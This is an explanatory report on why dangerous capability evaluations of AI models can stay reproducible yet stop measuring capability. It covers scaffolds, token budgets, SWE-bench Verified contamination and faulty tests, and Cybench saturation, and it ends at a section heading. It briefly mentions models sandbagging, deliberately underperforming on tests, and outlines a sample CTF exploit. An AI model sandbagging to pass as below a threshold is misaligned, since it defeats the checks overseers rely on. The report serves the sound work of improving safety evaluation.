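# When dangerous capability evaluations stay reproducible but stop measuring the capability

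## What these evaluations measure and how a repeatable score can mislead

A dangerous capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm. Most concern help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, or AI research that a model does on its own. AI companies run them on new models, usually before release, and government institutes and independent evaluators run their own. Some are quick, such as a set of virology questions marked by software. Others take far longer, such as an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model.

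The results matter because companies and some governments have tied safety measures to them. A capability threshold is the level at which a policy or law requires stronger safeguards, such as tighter security against theft of the model. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, thresholds are a core part of the safety frameworks that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have published. If the tests place a model below the threshold, the company can use that result as a reason to release it with only ordinary protections.

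A score may still be repeatable months later, when the reason for relying on it is gone. The software around models improves, computing budgets grow and users find better ways of prompting, but a test that holds all of this fixed keeps producing the same score.

### From a task score to a decision

Thresholds tend to describe things that nobody can test directly, such as whether a model would significantly help people with a basic technical background to build and use a biological weapon. Evaluators instead use proxy tasks, which are smaller, safer substitutes for the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, break the usual procedure into four steps. Evaluators work out the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for them, try to get the model to do the tasks and, if it succeeds, trigger an action such as withholding release. The procedure also relies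 on the often unstated assumption that a model which fails the proxy tasks probably lacks the dangerous capability and is safe to deploy.

That assumption combines several inferences, and each needs evidence that the one before it does not supply. If a model solves 30 of 100 hacking exercises, the score describes its performance on those exercises. Evaluators infer from it that the model can find and exploit software flaws with a certain level of skill. They then infer what people could do with the model, such as whether a criminal group with modest funds could use it to break into a real company. Next, they estimate the risk, which depends on how many such groups exist, what defences they would meet and how much damage they would do. Finally, they decide whether the model is above the threshold.

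Evaluators can choose how much of this chain to test by experiment. The Forum distinguishes three designs. A relative capability assessment compares a new model's scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe, and leaves nearly everything else to inference. A bottleneck assessment tests one skill that experts believe stands between an attacker and serious harm, such as carrying out laboratory protocols. In a threat simulation, participants act out a long stretch of the scenario with and without the model, which tests more of the chain but takes far more resources. With all three designs, someone still has to argue from the result to the decision, and that argument often goes unwritten. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) notes that system cards, the technical reports that companies publish with their models, present observed behaviour alongside safety conclusions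 but rarely explain how the two are connected.

### Reproducibility and construct validity

Reproducibility means getting the same score when someone repeats the same test on the same model in the same configuration. Psychologists call a closely related property of tests reliability. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the capability its users think it measures.

The second term comes from 1950s psychology, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the classic account of it. A construct, in this sense, is an attribute that testers postulate but cannot observe directly, such as proneness to anxiety. A college that only wants to predict first-year grades can check its entrance test against those grades. Anxiety has no comparable measure, so the tester has to collect many kinds of evidence and check whether they are consistent. Evaluators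 have the same problem with a model's ability to help with a biological attack, because the evidence that would settle the question is a real attack, which everybody is trying to prevent.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, describe reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and say that validity is shown by agreement between methods as different as possible. Running a fixed test twice uses methods that are about as similar as possible, so matching scores show that the test is reliable but not that it is valid.

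Campbell and Fiske give the example of a 1937 study that used an activity wheel to measure hunger and thirst in laboratory animals. Repeat measurements agreed well, with test-retest correlations of 0.83 for hunger and 0.92 for thirst, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But the hunger scores also correlated with the thirst scores at 0.87, so the wheel barely distinguished the two drives. Campbell and Fiske concluded that much of the consistency came from the apparatus. They argued that every test score reflects both the trait being measured and the method used to measure it. By that reasoning, a model's score on a hacking test partly reflects the software through which the model acts.

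Some reproducibility is still necessary, because a score that varies between 10% and 50% across runs supports no conclusion. But once a score is stable enough to interpret, making it more reproducible does not help show that the test measures the capability. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), a study of tests for AI agents, repeats the old warning that a benchmark can be reliable but invalid.

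Validity can also change while a test stays the same. The psychologist Samuel Messick held that validity belongs to the meaning people give to the scores, not to the test itself. Because that meaning depends on who takes the test and in what setting, *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) calls validity "an evolving property". An earlier report, *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (Messick, 1990), describes validity as a matter of degree, which new findings can strengthen or undermine.

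Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, turned this view into a working method. The tester writes out every inference between the test performance and the final decision, states what each one assumes, and checks them one at a time. If any inference fails, the proposed use of the score fails too, even if the others are sound. The argument from 30 solved exercises to a release decision is a chain of such inferences.

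*Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a validity framework for AI evaluation, begins by having evaluators decide and state what their claim is about before they look for evidence. For example, "This model solves 30% of these exercises" and "this model has limited hacking ability" are different claims. The American standards agency NIST lists confusing these two kinds of claim among the open problems of AI measurement, since claims about a capability often don't match what the benchmark measured.

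### Configuration and elicitation

A configuration is everything besides the test items that affects a score. Its main parts are these:

- the model version, which may differ from the one the public gets;
- the scaffold, meaning the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act;
- the tools themselves, such as a command line or a web browser, and the tool interface, the format through which the model calls them and receives their results, including what carries over between calls;
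- the prompts;
- the budget of time, attempts and text, the last of which is the token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write during one attempt at a task;
- the safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters;
- the scoring rule, for example whether one success in several tries counts as a solution.

Every score measures a model in a particular configuration. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) shows this by varying how much of the work the scaffold does. When the scaffold handles every critical step and the model only fills in templates, the differences between models disappear. When the model has to do everything, the differences appear, but a weak model may then fail on a clerical step, and the score does not distinguish that from bad judgement. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, concludes more generally that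 a capability claim is only a claim about a testing configuration unless it includes an account of how the testers drew out the capability.

Elicitation is the attempt to draw out the most a model can do, through prompting, scaffolds, larger budgets or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what a more capable or determined user could.

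The choice of scaffold can change a model's score by a large amount. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models through three scaffolds on the same general-assistant tasks, which involve browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. One scaffold was a plain loop of thinking and acting, another split the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a full plan before using any tools. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 by 28 percentage points and that of GPT-5.5 by only 6. The 28-point figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting those as wrong answers halves it to 14. The plain loop also came with a different set of tools, so the scaffold was not quite the only thing that varied.

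Scores also depend on how many tokens a model is allowed to use. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave recent models between ten and a thousand times the usual token budgets. Scores rose substantially on tests of hacking, mathematics and command-line work, and less on some others. With the large budgets, newer models usually scored higher and solved harder tasks, so a small fixed budget can understate the capability of each generation by more than the last.

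### What a low score can rule out

A high score is stronger evidence about a model's capability than a low score. If a model breaks into a test machine, it can do so, and no later discovery will change that. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe such results as lower bounds on what the model can do. But safety decisions mostly need an upper bound, so they rest on rule-out tests, in which evaluators take a low score as evidence that a model is below a capability threshold.

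The reasoning behind a rule-out test is that nobody could cause the harm with a model that cannot do the task, and that this model cannot do the task. The first premise holds only if the task is necessary for the harm. If there is another route, failure on the task proves little. For example, the Forum notes that a model that fails a test on devising new biological threats might still help an attacker in ways the evaluators never examined.

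The second premise is that the model cannot do the task, but a test can show only that it did not. A failed test supports the premise only if elicitation was adequate. Barnett and Thiergart cite a case from 2024 in which it was plainly inadequate. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a class of memory errors. With a new scaffold from Project Naptime, a Google security research effort, the same model exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them when given several attempts. The 5% score therefore reflected a limit of the original scaffold rather than of the model.

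From such cases Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot set upper bounds on capability, because no principled method exists for telling when elicitation is complete. Applied strictly, this would make every rule-out test meaningless, but they allow an exception where the worry is misuse by people, since evaluators then only have to get more out of the model than attackers would. Evaluators can do this by testing a helpful-only model, a version without its trained refusals, and training it further on the dangerous tasks. Their advantage lasts only as long as attackers cannot steal or download the model and do the same. Barnett and Thiergart think this condition can be met in principle, but that the evaluations of 2024 did not meet it.

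The Forum, which represents industry, takes a similar position. It matches elicitation effort to what the relevant adversaries could realistically manage, and it suggests either leaving a margin for better techniques or treating a result as valid for a limited time. It also concedes that a model may fail a bottleneck test with today's tools but pass it with later ones. A good rule-out test therefore supports, at most, a claim like "no attacker of this kind, using the methods known at this date, could get this model to do it." The attacker and the date are essential parts of that claim, but people tend to leave them out when they summarize it.

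Harm that a model might cause by acting on its own is harder to rule out. No human attacker's skill sets the standard for elicitation, so evaluators would have to come close to the model's true limit. The model might also deliberately underperform on the test (sandbagging). Barnett and Thiergart know of no way to justify a claim of full elicitation in this case. They are equally sceptical of tests meant to give early warning about future models. These tests look for precursor skills and assume they will appear well before the dangerous capability, which is not guaranteed.

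They do hope that later models might need less scaffolding and so be easier to elicit, but they call this very uncertain. The evidence since then is mixed at best. The choice of scaffold made little difference to GPT-5.5's performance, but Starace found that among Anthropic's models, the most capable one gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder tasks.

### A hypothetical test at 30% and 62%

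The numbers in this example are invented. A developer requires only ordinary safeguards for a model that scores below 50% on a fixed set of hacking tasks. In January, evaluators test a model in a fixed configuration, and it scores 30%, plus or minus 2 points. In June, somebody publishes a better scaffold. In December, the evaluators repeat the January test exactly and get the same result. They then test the same model with the new scaffold, and the model solves 62% of the tasks.

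| Claim | In January | In December |
|---|---|---|
| In the original configuration, the model solves about 30% of the tasks | Holds | Holds |
| The score is reproducible | Not yet known over time | Holds |
| Attackers using available methods would get less than 50% out of the model | Supported, if elicitation was adequate for the time | False |
| The model needs only ordinary safeguards | Supported on the same condition | No longer supported |

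The 2-point margin of error covered only the variation between runs of one configuration, so it did not reflect how much the score depended on the scaffold. Four times as many runs would cut the margin to about 1 point, but the estimate would still be centred on 30%. The new scaffold raised the score by 32 points, sixteen times the stated margin.

Let S(m, c) be the average score of model m in configuration c, and let C(t) be the set of configurations that the relevant attackers could put together at time t. The repeated test measures S(m, c₀) for one fixed configuration c₀, but the threshold concerns the maximum of S(m, c) over all of C(t). As long as c₀ is in C(t), the test score cannot exceed that maximum, though it can fall below it. Each newly published scaffold enlarges C(t), which can raise the maximum but cannot lower it, so the test score can stay the same while the maximum rises.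 A company can shrink C(t) by withdrawing the model or tightening its safeguards, but not if people have already downloaded the model's weights.

Whether the January conclusion was wrong when the developer drew it depends on its wording. The model did not change between January and December, so a claim about what it could do under ideal handling was false from the start, although nobody knew. A claim about what attackers could get out of it with the methods available may well have been true in January, but it stopped being true in June, even though neither the model nor the test had changed.

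A jump of this size is realistic. Starace reports a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on a software engineering benchmark with light elicitation and 62.2% with more. Starace also describes Ndzomga's 2026 comparison of 33 scaffolds, in which changing the scaffold made absolute scores hard to predict but left the ranking of the systems stable. Such scores can still rank systems on a leaderboard, but they can't reliably show whether a system has crossed a threshold, because that depends on the absolute score.

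### Errors in both directions

So far, the old test has given scores that are too low. Messick's account of invalid scores also covers scores that are too high. Irrelevant difficulty makes scores too low, as when slow readers lose marks on a history exam. Irrelevant easiness makes them too high, as when a question's wording gives away the answer or the test-taker already knows the passage.

A clumsy tool interface, a token budget that runs out halfway or a trained refusal will lower a model's score, which is then weak evidence of what the model could do with a different user or setup. Contamination, the presence of test items or answers in a model's training data or in sources it can reach during the test, will raise the score. *The Evaluation Differential* describes a model recognising a benchmark and retrieving the answer key, so that its score partly reflected its skill at web research.

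A test can overstate risk even when nobody cheats, because its tasks may be easier than the real thing. The Forum acknowledges that standard hacking exercises capture only limited aspects of real attacks. Biology benchmarks leave out the difficulty of obtaining dangerous materials and specialised facilities. Suppose the tasks in the hypothetical test involve small, undefended machines. The model's 62% score still refutes the argument that it is below the threshold, because the developer set the threshold at 50% of those tasks. But the score does not show that a criminal group could use the model to break into a well-defended company. Finding that out would take a different test, and the result might show that the threshold was in the wrong place.

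A single score can reflect both elicitation that was too weak and tasks that were too easy, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. The Forum says developers may lean towards caution when deciding which models to examine further, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running an extra round of tests. That caution makes sense when deciding whether to test again, but less sense when deciding whether to restrict a useful model for a long time, because a false alarm then does real harm.

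The evidence is thinnest on how far test results carry over to the real world. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of whether AI systems might slip out of their developers' control. None earned a high rating for external validity, the extent to which findings hold outside the experiment. Artificial settings may have produced some of the alarming results, but they may also hide risks that would appear in real use. Uuk and colleagues suspect that responsible researchers may never be able to run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous properties.

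## How scaffolds, leaked answers and faulty tests changed the meaning of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests models on fixing 500 real bugs from public Python projects. Although fixing bugs is not dangerous in itself, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the set as part of the company's work under the Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. At the time, OpenAI treated the ability to do software engineering unaided as a key part of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy.

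In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to stop too. Although the 500 tasks and the scoring rule had stayed the same, the meaning of a score had changed because scaffolds had improved, answers had leaked into training data, and faulty tests accounted for a growing share of the tasks that models still failed.

### Building and scoring a task

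The original SWE-bench, from 2023, takes its tasks from the history of 12 open-source projects. Each task starts from a bug report that a developer later resolved. The developer's fix came with tests, small programs that check whether the code behaves correctly. SWE-bench uses the fix as the reference solution, known as the gold patch, and uses the tests to grade submitted solutions.

The model receives the bug report and the project's code from before the fix, but not the tests or the gold patch. After the model edits the code, the evaluation software runs two groups of tests. The first group, which fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code, shows whether the bug is gone. The second group, which passes both before and after the fix, shows whether the model has broken anything else. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved.

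In one sound task, the bug report describes a function in SymPy, an algebra library, that crashes on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". The test calls the function with that input and checks that it returns the right expression, so any working repair passes, however the model writes it.

The tests run inside a Docker container, an isolated software environment with fixed versions of Python and the packages the project needs. Some correct fixes had failed only because the environment was badly configured, so OpenAI and the SWE-bench team built this setup for the 2024 release. Containers also make scores easier to reproduce, since every evaluator runs the tests under the same conditions.

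In 2024, OpenAI mainly worried that the original SWE-bench made models look weaker than they were. It had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks, with three developers rating each one, and threw out any task in which at least one of the three found a serious problem. That removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose the 500 in SWE-bench Verified from the rest. With the best open-source scaffold, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% of the original.

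### Better scaffolds

Scores already depended heavily on the scaffold. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller, easier subset of the original tasks, GPT-4 solved 2.7% with an early scaffold that retrieved relevant-looking files and put them in the prompt, and 28.3% with a later scaffold called CodeR. OpenAI concluded that anyone assessing risk has to allow for what outsiders may build around a model, and that OpenAI should repeat its own evaluations during and after training.

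OpenAI then used SWE-bench Verified as an autonomy test for its o1 models. In the system card, it reported scores of 41.3% for o1-preview and 40.9% for o1, and said that better scaffolding, more test-time compute or further training would probably raise o1's performance. In the later study by Pimpale and colleagues, more elicitation nearly doubled Claude Sonnet 3.5's score on the same benchmark.

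### Leaked answers

The tasks come from popular public projects, so the bug reports, fixes and related discussions are on the internet, where AI developers collect training data. OpenAI warned in 2024 that models were likely to have seen this material. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports what the company found when it checked whether they had.

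The first sign was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that isn't explicitly requested in the bug report. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 noted that Django added this parameter around version 4.1, which it could have learned from the release notes. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark. In the six months before the announcement, the best published score had risen by 6 points, from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI did not show that GPT-5.2 solved all 31 tasks from memory, but leakage on that scale would be enough to produce a rise of that size.

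OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task, to see what they could recall without access to the code. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per task and could change its approach as it went. All three models it questioned reproduced gold patches or exact details of the task text for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that one fix had changed and quoted a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave the corrected line from another fix when the prompt contained only the task's identifier.

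GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed some of them in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such leaks. The examples show that the models had memorised some tasks, but OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks affected or how many points memorisation added to a score.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closer to an answer by disguising the projects. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions consistently, reordered the code, and rewrote passages near the bug without changing what they did. They left the bug itself unchanged and still used the original tests to check fixes. Across four models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v4-Flash, scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points.

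Disguising code might simply make it harder to work with, so Chen and colleagues applied the same changes to tasks that appeared after the models' release, which the models could hardly have memorised. The models needed more steps on those tasks, but their scores held up. This comparison is the best evidence that familiarity with the projects was raising scores on the older set. It does not separate memory of the particular fix from general knowledge of how Django or SymPy is organised, which would also help a programmer in real work.

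In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect for recent models. They removed each task for which they inferred that the model had trained on the project and that the fix was still in the project's code at the time of training. On tasks of medium difficulty, the success rates of the ten best leaderboard entries fell by more than 20% of their original value. The drop was 40% for entries from 2023 but only 5% for those from 2025, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that newer models rely less on memorised fixes.

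The two results conflict less than they appear to. Wu and colleagues compared different groups of tasks, and their medium group in SWE-bench Verified has at most 45 tasks, so a few of them can change the result. Their method also counts a task as clean if developers later replaced the fix, even if the model had been exposed to the original fix through release notes or an online discussion. Chen and colleagues compared each task with a disguised copy of itself, which avoids both problems.

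Newer models still memorise code. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which models build whole programs from a specification, measured how much of the generated code matched the public original in runs of 12 tokens. More than half of Claude Fable 5's code matched in 30 of 186 tasks, while eight other models did not reach that level in any task. A leak can therefore help one model and not another, which distorts rankings as well as absolute scores. Some developers now try to correct for this. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screens several SWE-bench sets for signs of memorisation and leaves the flagged problems out of its headline figures.

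### Faulty tests

OpenAI also checked whether the remaining failures came from the models or from flawed tasks. It ran its o3 model on the benchmark 64 times and picked out the 138 tasks, 27.6% of the set, that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4% of the 138 had faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible even for a very capable model or person.

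| Fault | Share of the 138 audited tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they demand one particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% | The tests for a fix to pylint, a code checker, import a function named `get_annotation`, a name the bug report never mentions |
| Tests too wide: they check for things the task did not ask for | 18.8% | A SymPy fix resolved three bugs, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one |
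| Other faults | 5.1% | |

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it picked because a strong model, o3, struggled with them. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. The 16.4% is a minimum, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. The selection also made overly lax tests hard to find. If a test accepts an incomplete fix, o3 would tend to solve the task every time, which would keep the task out of the audit.

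The 82 faulty tasks had always been in the set, but they mattered much more in 2026 than in 2024. When GPT-4o scored 33.2%, it failed 334 tasks, so the faulty ones could account for at most a quarter of its failures. A model that scores 80.9% fails only about 95 tasks, and the faulty ones could account for up to 86% of those. A model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%, so the benchmark can hardly measure further improvement in skill near that level.

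OpenAI found that models that had seen a problem in training were more likely to solve it, because they knew details that the tests required and the bug report left out. For example, a model that remembers the required function name can pass a narrow test that a competent programmer would fail. Among the highest scores, leaked answers and narrow tests together made the benchmark partly a test of recall.

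In February 2026 OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, in which its probes had found fewer and milder leaks. A later OpenAI audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. By then the best scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. This time the auditors also found lax tests that let incomplete fixes pass, and human reviewers named these as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark.

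### Why repetition did not reveal the problem

All of these faults persist from run to run. The pylint test always rejects a correct fix that gives the function a different name. A model's memory of a gold patch is stored in its weights, so it remains across runs. A weak scaffold imposes the same limits each time.

Suppose two hypothetical models are tested, and the 418 tasks not known to be faulty are all sound. Model A solves 390 of the sound tasks and none of the 82 faulty ones. Model B solves 365 of the sound tasks, plus 25 faulty ones because it has memorized what their tests require. Both score 78%, and may do so on every run, but A is better at programming. B would probably do worse than its score suggests on a private project it had never seen.

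Leaked answers can also hide a real change in capability. If the next model scores 3 points higher, the developer cannot tell from the score whether the model is better at programming or has seen more of the answers.

### Controlled comparisons of scaffolds

The early SWE-bench Lite scores came from leaderboard entries that differed in many ways at once. Two 2026 studies compared scaffolds under tighter control and seem at first to disagree about how much scaffolds matter.

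One is Starace's GAIA comparison, the source of the 28-point gap for Claude Opus 4.7. Starace fixed the hypotheses and methods in advance. Each model got three attempts at each of 139 questions with each scaffold, for a planned total of 6,255 runs. Excluding runs spoiled by a software fault, the models scored as follows on the 86 harder questions.

| Model | Plain loop | Planner, actor and rater | Plan first, then act |
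|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

The plain loop had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds and no text editor, so only the last two columns isolate the effect of scaffold structure. Opus's scores in those columns differ by about 1 point, so its 28-point gap may be due in large part to the tools. Structure alone still changed Haiku's score by 26 points and Gemini's by 11, in opposite directions, so no single scaffold works best for every model.

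A different model also ranks first in each column. This result is less certain, because the spoiled runs all came from Anthropic's models. If those runs count as wrong answers, Opus never ranks first, but Gemini and GPT-5.5 still change places. Starace also ran every model with reasoning mode off, so the figures may not apply to how people normally use them.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how models tend to behave rather than what they can do. It tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, for social bias, truthfulness, flattery of the user's opinions, and whether they refuse the right requests. The models answered either directly or through one of three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored answers. One scaffold was a loop with simple tools, another added a critic that reviewed the first answer, and the third, map-reduce, split the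 question into parts for separate calls and merged the results.

Averaged over all models and tests, 75.9% of direct answers counted as safe. The tool loop and the critic each lowered this by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin Gringras had set in advance for treating two setups as equivalent. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points. But the effects varied widely. On the flattery test, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

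Much of the score loss under map-reduce came from changes to the questions. Most of the tests are multiple choice, and when the scaffold split up a question, the calls that worked on the parts usually did not receive the answer options. When Gringras restored the options for 200 questions on bias and truthfulness, four of the five models tested recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss, while Llama 4 recovered none. In a separate experiment, changing multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones moved scores on the safety tests by about 5 to 20 points. The two formats needed different scoring methods, so that range reflects the scoring as well as the format.

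The small effect of the tool loop is consistent with the GAIA results. A model cannot do most GAIA tasks without browsing or opening files, but it can answer a multiple-choice question without tools. In Gringras's tool-loop runs, only about a quarter of the recorded answers involved a tool call. The rest ended after a single call to the model, so the scaffold played almost no part in them. Tests of hacking or autonomous research are much closer to GAIA in their need for tools, so the small average effect in Gringras's study is a poor guide to how much a scaffold matters there.

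The study has other limits. A configuration error gave the scaffolds a lower limit on answer length than planned, and Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, helped build the test software. Excluding Opus reduces the map-reduce effect to 5.6 points.

### What a tool interface keeps between calls

A score can also change when the scaffold looks the same but passes different information back to the model. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they call a tool. When the tool returns its result, the scaffold sends the model a new request containing the conversation so far. Depending on the interface, that request may omit the earlier reasoning, in which case the model has only a record of its actions and has to work out its plan again.

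MiniMax (2025), a Chinese AI developer, noticed that many users' software was dropping its M2 model's reasoning and measured the difference this made. It said the root cause was Chat Completions, a widely used OpenAI interface that had no way to send reasoning back.

| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning discarded |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 |
| GAIA | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts on the web) | 44.0 | 31.4 |
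| Tau² (customer service with tools) | 87 | 64 |

The difference is 2.2 points, or 11 tasks, on SWE-bench Verified, and ten times as large on Tau². OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025) reports a similar improvement for OpenAI's models, about 3% on SWE-bench with the same prompt and setup.

An experiment in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) suggests that a model depends less on its earlier reasoning once it has saved its work to files. In an office task, deleting all of the model's earlier reasoning partway through lowered its score from 0.87 to 0.67, but keeping only the most recent piece preserved the full score. Once the model had saved its code to disk, deleting the later reasoning did not change its score, although the model then wrote more than twice as much new reasoning. In a bug-fixing task, the model can reread most of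 its progress in the edited files, whereas in a web search or a conversation, more of the progress may exist only in the reasoning.

In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026), keeping Qwen3.8-Flash's earlier reasoning lowered its average score on three of four conversational tasks and raised it on the fourth. Evaluators therefore have to test each model with and without its earlier reasoning on each kind of task. Mistakenly removing that reasoning is easy to miss, because the model still produces normal-looking attempts and a repeatable score.

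### When a fixed scaffold is the right choice

Evaluators still have good reason to keep one simple scaffold. If one company tests its model with an elaborate scaffold and another uses a plain one, nobody can tell how much of the difference in scores comes from the models. Using the same scaffold, tools and budget for every model removes this source of confusion. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes how the research group runs models itself on 484 of the tasks with a common scaffold.

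This is the right method for comparing models in a given setup, or for measuring how much newer models have improved in it. The models' order often holds in other setups too. FriendliAI's *MiniMax M2.5* page compares MiniMax's M2.5 with Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, using two coding scaffolds. M2.5 scored slightly higher with both, 79.7 to 78.9 with the first and 76.1 to 75.9 with the second, although both models scored about 3 points lower with the second. The GAIA results show that the order can also change, so a ranking strictly applies only to the setup in which the evaluators measured it.

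Even a common scaffold changes over time. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its own in February 2026, and METR, an independent evaluator, has also changed its test software. After such a change, evaluators need to rerun old models before comparing their scores with those of new models.

A safety threshold, by contrast, concerns how much anyone with access to a model could get it to do. Suppose evaluators in 2024 had tested GPT-4 and a rival model with the early scaffold that gave GPT-4 its 2.7% on SWE-bench Lite. They would have compared the models fairly but missed that GPT-4 could already score 28.3% with CodeR. To assess a model against a threshold, evaluators need the best scaffold they can find or build for it, even if the scaffolds differ between models.

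Starace recommends running at least one alternative scaffold to see whether a score is fragile. A large difference is a clear sign that the first score was too low to rely on. A small difference is weaker evidence that the score is reliable, because both scaffolds may share the same flaw, such as an interface that discards the model's reasoning.

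## Capture-the-flag hacking tests that models now solve completely

Cybench, a set of hacking exercises from 2024, stopped being useful because the best models now solve every task in it that Anthropic runs. SWE-bench Verified stopped being useful before models could solve all of it, since many of the tasks they still failed were faulty.

### A capture-the-flag task

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise, the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve a secret string, the flag. Since nobody should be able to read the flag without breaking in, a script can grade the attempt by checking the submitted string.

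*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a website that asks for a password and several one-time codes. The player receives the site's source code with a dummy flag in it, while the real flag is on a server. The code contains two mistakes. One file reveals the administrator's username and password, and another checks the one-time codes so loosely that a value of the wrong type passes. The player logs in to the server with the leaked password, sends such a value in place of the codes and reads the flag.

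Cybench has 40 of these tasks, from four professional-level competitions. They cover cryptography, web security, reverse engineering, forensics, exploitation of software flaws and miscellaneous skills. Zhang and colleagues measured each task's difficulty by the time the fastest human team needed in the original competition, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours.

The best of the eight models they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven tasks (17.5%) with one attempt at each. Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. Zhang and colleagues intended the benchmark "to remain relevant for years to come."

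### From 17.5% to 100%

By February 2026, about 18 months later, Anthropic considered Cybench saturated. Its model Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 93% of single attempts and solved every task at least once in 30 tries. In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported that the new model had succeeded in every attempt, and said that the benchmark was "no longer sufficiently informative" about the best models.

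The table gives scores from three of Anthropic's system cards as pass@1, the average chance that a single attempt succeeds. The first column comes from the Opus 4.5 card. The last column uses the values that *Section 3*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card, gives for its bar chart.

| Model | Opus 4.5 card (39 tasks) | Opus 4.6 card (37 tasks) | Mythos Preview card (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
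| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | | | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | | | 1.00 |

Opus 4.5 has three different scores. Anthropic left out one task, then three, then five, citing practical constraints such as infrastructure. Before the April card, it also found that its software had marked some correct answers as wrong. If the 35 remaining tasks were all among the earlier 37, dropping two that Opus 4.5 never solved would have raised its score from 0.79 to about 0.84 at most. The other 5 points would then need another cause, most likely the corrected marking. The full 10-point increase, with no change in the model, is about half the gain from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5.

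The 17.5% from 2024 is even harder to compare with these scores. Zhang and colleagues gave each model 15 steps, and their scaffold kept only the last three in memory. Anthropic gave its models a code editor, several terminals at once and standard hacking tools. Some of the rise since 2024 therefore comes from a better setup, but the differences within each column more likely come from the models.

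### What a perfect score still shows

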